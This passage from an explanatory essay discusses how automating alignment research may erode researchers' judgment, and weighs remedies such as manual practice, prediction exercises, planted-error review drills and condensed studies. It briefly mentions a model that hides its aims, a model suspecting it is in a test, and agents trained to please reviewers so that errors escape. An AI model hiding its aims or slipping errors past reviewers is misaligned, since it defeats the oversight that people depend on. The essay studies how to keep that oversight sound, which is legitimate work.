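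Newcomers may gain if Claude is a better teacher than a busy senior colleague, but they will all have the same teacher. A comment on *Alignment is not solved* argues that science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that research done by one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose this protection. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about agents that share training data and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Some people in AI safety also fear that the field will drift towards questions that current models handle well.

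Advice from a shared model can make a group less accurate even as it makes each member more accurate. Suppose five reviewers are each independently right 70 per cent of the time, so that their majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time. If they always accept the answer of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, each reviewer improves by 10 percentage points, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. They would do better to record their own verdicts before asking the model.

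### How long people's judgment will matter

Today's experts may be enough if the transition to automated research is short. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, predicted that by the end of 2028 an AI system would more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself without human help, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a plant where operators stay for 40 years, only 5 per cent would be replaced in two years.

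The AI safety workforce is much newer. Transformer estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, and six times as many in 2025. The workforce therefore grew by about 29 per cent a year. If it kept growing at that rate for another two years, about 40 per cent of the researchers would have joined in those two years, even if nobody left.

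During a short transition, a company could still reserve its most important decisions for people with long experience, who could refresh any skills that faded. Failure to learn would therefore be much less serious. But nobody knows in advance how long the transition will last. A company that trains no successors because it expects to need experienced people for only two more years will be in trouble if it needs them for ten.

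The remaining judgments may also be automated. In 129 cases where researchers had taken a detour, Anthropic's best model of April 2026 had the better idea 64 per cent of the time. The company ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. With an even mix of the two sets, the model would be ahead in about 42 per cent of cases, but nobody knows what mix would represent ordinary research.

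In August 2026, models were still worse than people at the hardest kind of choice. Baig and colleagues built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals that researchers had confidently given clearly different scores. They estimated that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. On 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, it did so 69 per cent of the time.

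The benchmark measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. The benchmark can therefore show that a model's judgment is getting closer to the researchers' but not that it has become better than theirs. One of the people who built it wrote in the online discussion of *TASTE* that it was unclear how well training on one such benchmark would carry over to others.

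Leike's goal is a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. If companies build one, a later decline in human judgment may do little harm. But the companies first have to decide whether they have succeeded. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they had no standard test of whether a model was ready to do alignment research, and they didn't agree on what would be good enough. People therefore need sound judgment at least until they make that decision, even if agents have taken over much of the other work.

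### Keeping some work by hand

A company can try to make any of the five premises false, but there is little evidence for any of the remedies. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

The simplest remedy is to stop automating everything that can be automated. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in each shift. Operators sometimes arranged this themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem they know Claude could solve, to stay sharp. Osmani recommends that people keep doing by hand the key tasks whose loss would most damage their competence, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *ШІ краде здатність думати самостійно*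 (2026).

In the invented 40-hour week, each four-hour judgment came with 16 hours of routine and middling work, so a researcher who now makes 10 judgments a week relies on agents for 160 hours of such work. Suppose researchers who do none of this work by hand judge correctly 70 per cent of the time, and those who redo a sample of it judge correctly 80 per cent of the time. The table compares three policies over ten weeks.

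| Work redone by hand | Hours a week | Judgments made | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Three routine tasks and one middling task a week | 3 | 93 | 74 | 19 |
| A tenth of everything the agents do | 11 | 71 | 57 | 14 |

Three hours of practice a week takes up 7.5 per cent of the researcher's time. In this example, it produces more right answers and fewer wrong ones than no practice. It would still produce more right answers as long as it raised accuracy by more than about 6 percentage points. Redoing a tenth of the work leads to the fewest mistakes but also 13 fewer right answers than no practice.

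Redoing a tenth of the agents' work takes a lot of time because they produce so much. People presumably do not need more practice to keep a skill when the agents produce more, so a fixed number of hours makes more sense for maintaining skills. A percentage is better for checking the agents, and a company could have other agents do part of the checking.

Real research tasks can take longer than those in the invented week. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make some training code run four times as fast. One such task a month would take 48 to 96 hours a year, or 2.5 to 5 per cent of a 1,920-hour working year. Claude can make the same code run about 52 times as fast, so the researcher's version would be useful only as practice. Managers may find practice hard to justify during a 90-hour week, and a company that wanted it to continue would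 have to set aside time for it.

The time required is easier to estimate than the benefit. Nobody has shown that three hours a week would keep a researcher at 80 per cent, or which tasks would do it. Transcripts are a better candidate than training code for someone who judges whether a model is safe.

### Practising on questions with known answers

Other remedies would teach judgment without routine work. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach operators how a process generally behaves, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. A trainer can also use a simulator to present known but rare faults that are new to the trainee. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so people can prepare for one only by practising general problem-solving strategies.

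Alignment researchers rarely need fast reactions, so records of finished projects might serve as their simulator. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the documents, meeting notes and code from a completed project, and measuring how well they continue it compared with people. A company could train junior researchers with the same material. For example, Anthropic's 256 moments from real sessions would make a 64-hour course at 15 minutes each. The trainee would read each session up to the decision, propose a next step, and then see what the researcher did and how it turned out. One weakness is that if the trainee proposed a different step, the record would not show how that step would have turned out.

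Researchers could also predict each result before they see it. Osmani's *Cognitive Surrender* explains why this might help, using a distinction from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over a task but still judges whether the answer is sensible, whereas in cognitive surrender they never form their own answer to compare with the AI's. Osmani advises forming a hypothesis first, then looking for evidence against the AI's answer.

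Making five predictions a week, at three minutes each, would take 15 minutes a week and produce 240 predictions in a 48-week year. Suppose a researcher was 80 per cent sure of 100 of them. If that confidence was justified, about 80 should be right, and the number would seldom fall below 72 by chance. A researcher who got only 65 right would know that they had been overconfident. A researcher who faced a decision five times a year would need 20 years to collect 100 cases, even if the outcomes became known.

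Nobody seems to have tested whether such practice makes alignment researchers better at judging evidence. The specialists who predicted benchmark results at about chance had plenty of room to improve, but the task may be one that people cannot learn to do well. People learn from making predictions only if they eventually see the results. The shop researcher can predict the 18 per cent, and perhaps the number of complaints in the six months after release, but cannot learn this way about a model that successfully hides its aims.

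Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them using agents. The exercise would show which errors get through and which review methods work best. It would also give reviewers feedback on what they had missed, which they seldom get in ordinary work.

The results could help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60 per cent, and also find 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 12/0.6 = 20 real errors, of which 8 remain. With only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 45 to 75 per cent, so there could have been between 16 and 27 real errors. The estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to find than planted ones, as Bowkis and colleagues expect when developers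 train agents to satisfy human reviewers.

Someone has to create the errors and then remove them all before anybody relies on the papers. Bainbridge pointed out another drawback when discussing ways to keep operators alert. Operators will stop trusting an automatic system if a company deliberately makes it fail more often. Planting the errors in a separate training collection, and telling reviewers they are there, can avoid this problem, but reviewers may read that collection more carefully than their normal work.

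### Making the remaining judgments easier

A company could instead try to make the remaining work easier. Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", in which an agent periodically replaces a large body of research with a few new studies designed to preserve what researchers learned from it. A second agent sees only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. If it correctly predicts 180 of 200, for example, the condensed version scores 0.9. Developers can train agents to raise that score.

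This is still only a proposal, but people could read five studies much more carefully than 200 and keep up with the field more easily. Bowkis and colleagues also expect shared weaknesses to be easier to account for when there are fewer studies. But the score measures whether the condensed version preserves the original conclusions, not whether they are true. If all 200 studies rely on the same false assumption, five studies that also rely on it could score very well. The condensed version may also leave out a detail that nobody thought important, such as the shop model's suspicion that it was in a test.

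Some evidence supports having researchers discuss their judgements. Baig and colleagues divided the four researchers who scored each set of proposals into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements and then revised its scores. Agreement with the other pair rose from 53 per cent to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues counted only the revised preferences held with strong confidence. Because this measure compares different pairs, the rise does not simply reflect two people persuading each other. Some disagreements turned out to have mundane causes, such as one person misreading a proposal.

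However, the researchers may have felt most confident about the easiest choices, so discussion probably does not account for the whole rise. Researchers can also agree and still be wrong. Still, discussion takes little besides two people's time, and it restores some of the contact with colleagues that Anthropic's staff said they had lost.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose trials of how people and agents should work together. Teams of non-experts would use agents to solve research problems whose answers are known but too recent to be in the model's training data. The researchers running the trials would vary each team's structure and review methods, and measure which arrangements led to correct answers.

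Such a trial could test whether routine work supports judgment by randomly assigning some teams to do part of it by hand. Detecting a difference between 70 and 80 per cent would take about 290 judgments in each group, which 29 teams per group could provide by solving ten problems each, if their judgments were independent. A trial lasting a few weeks would mainly show whether people judge better when they have followed the work closely. To find out whether newcomers fail to learn without routine work, a company would have to keep some of them doing it for years and compare them with colleagues who had never done any.
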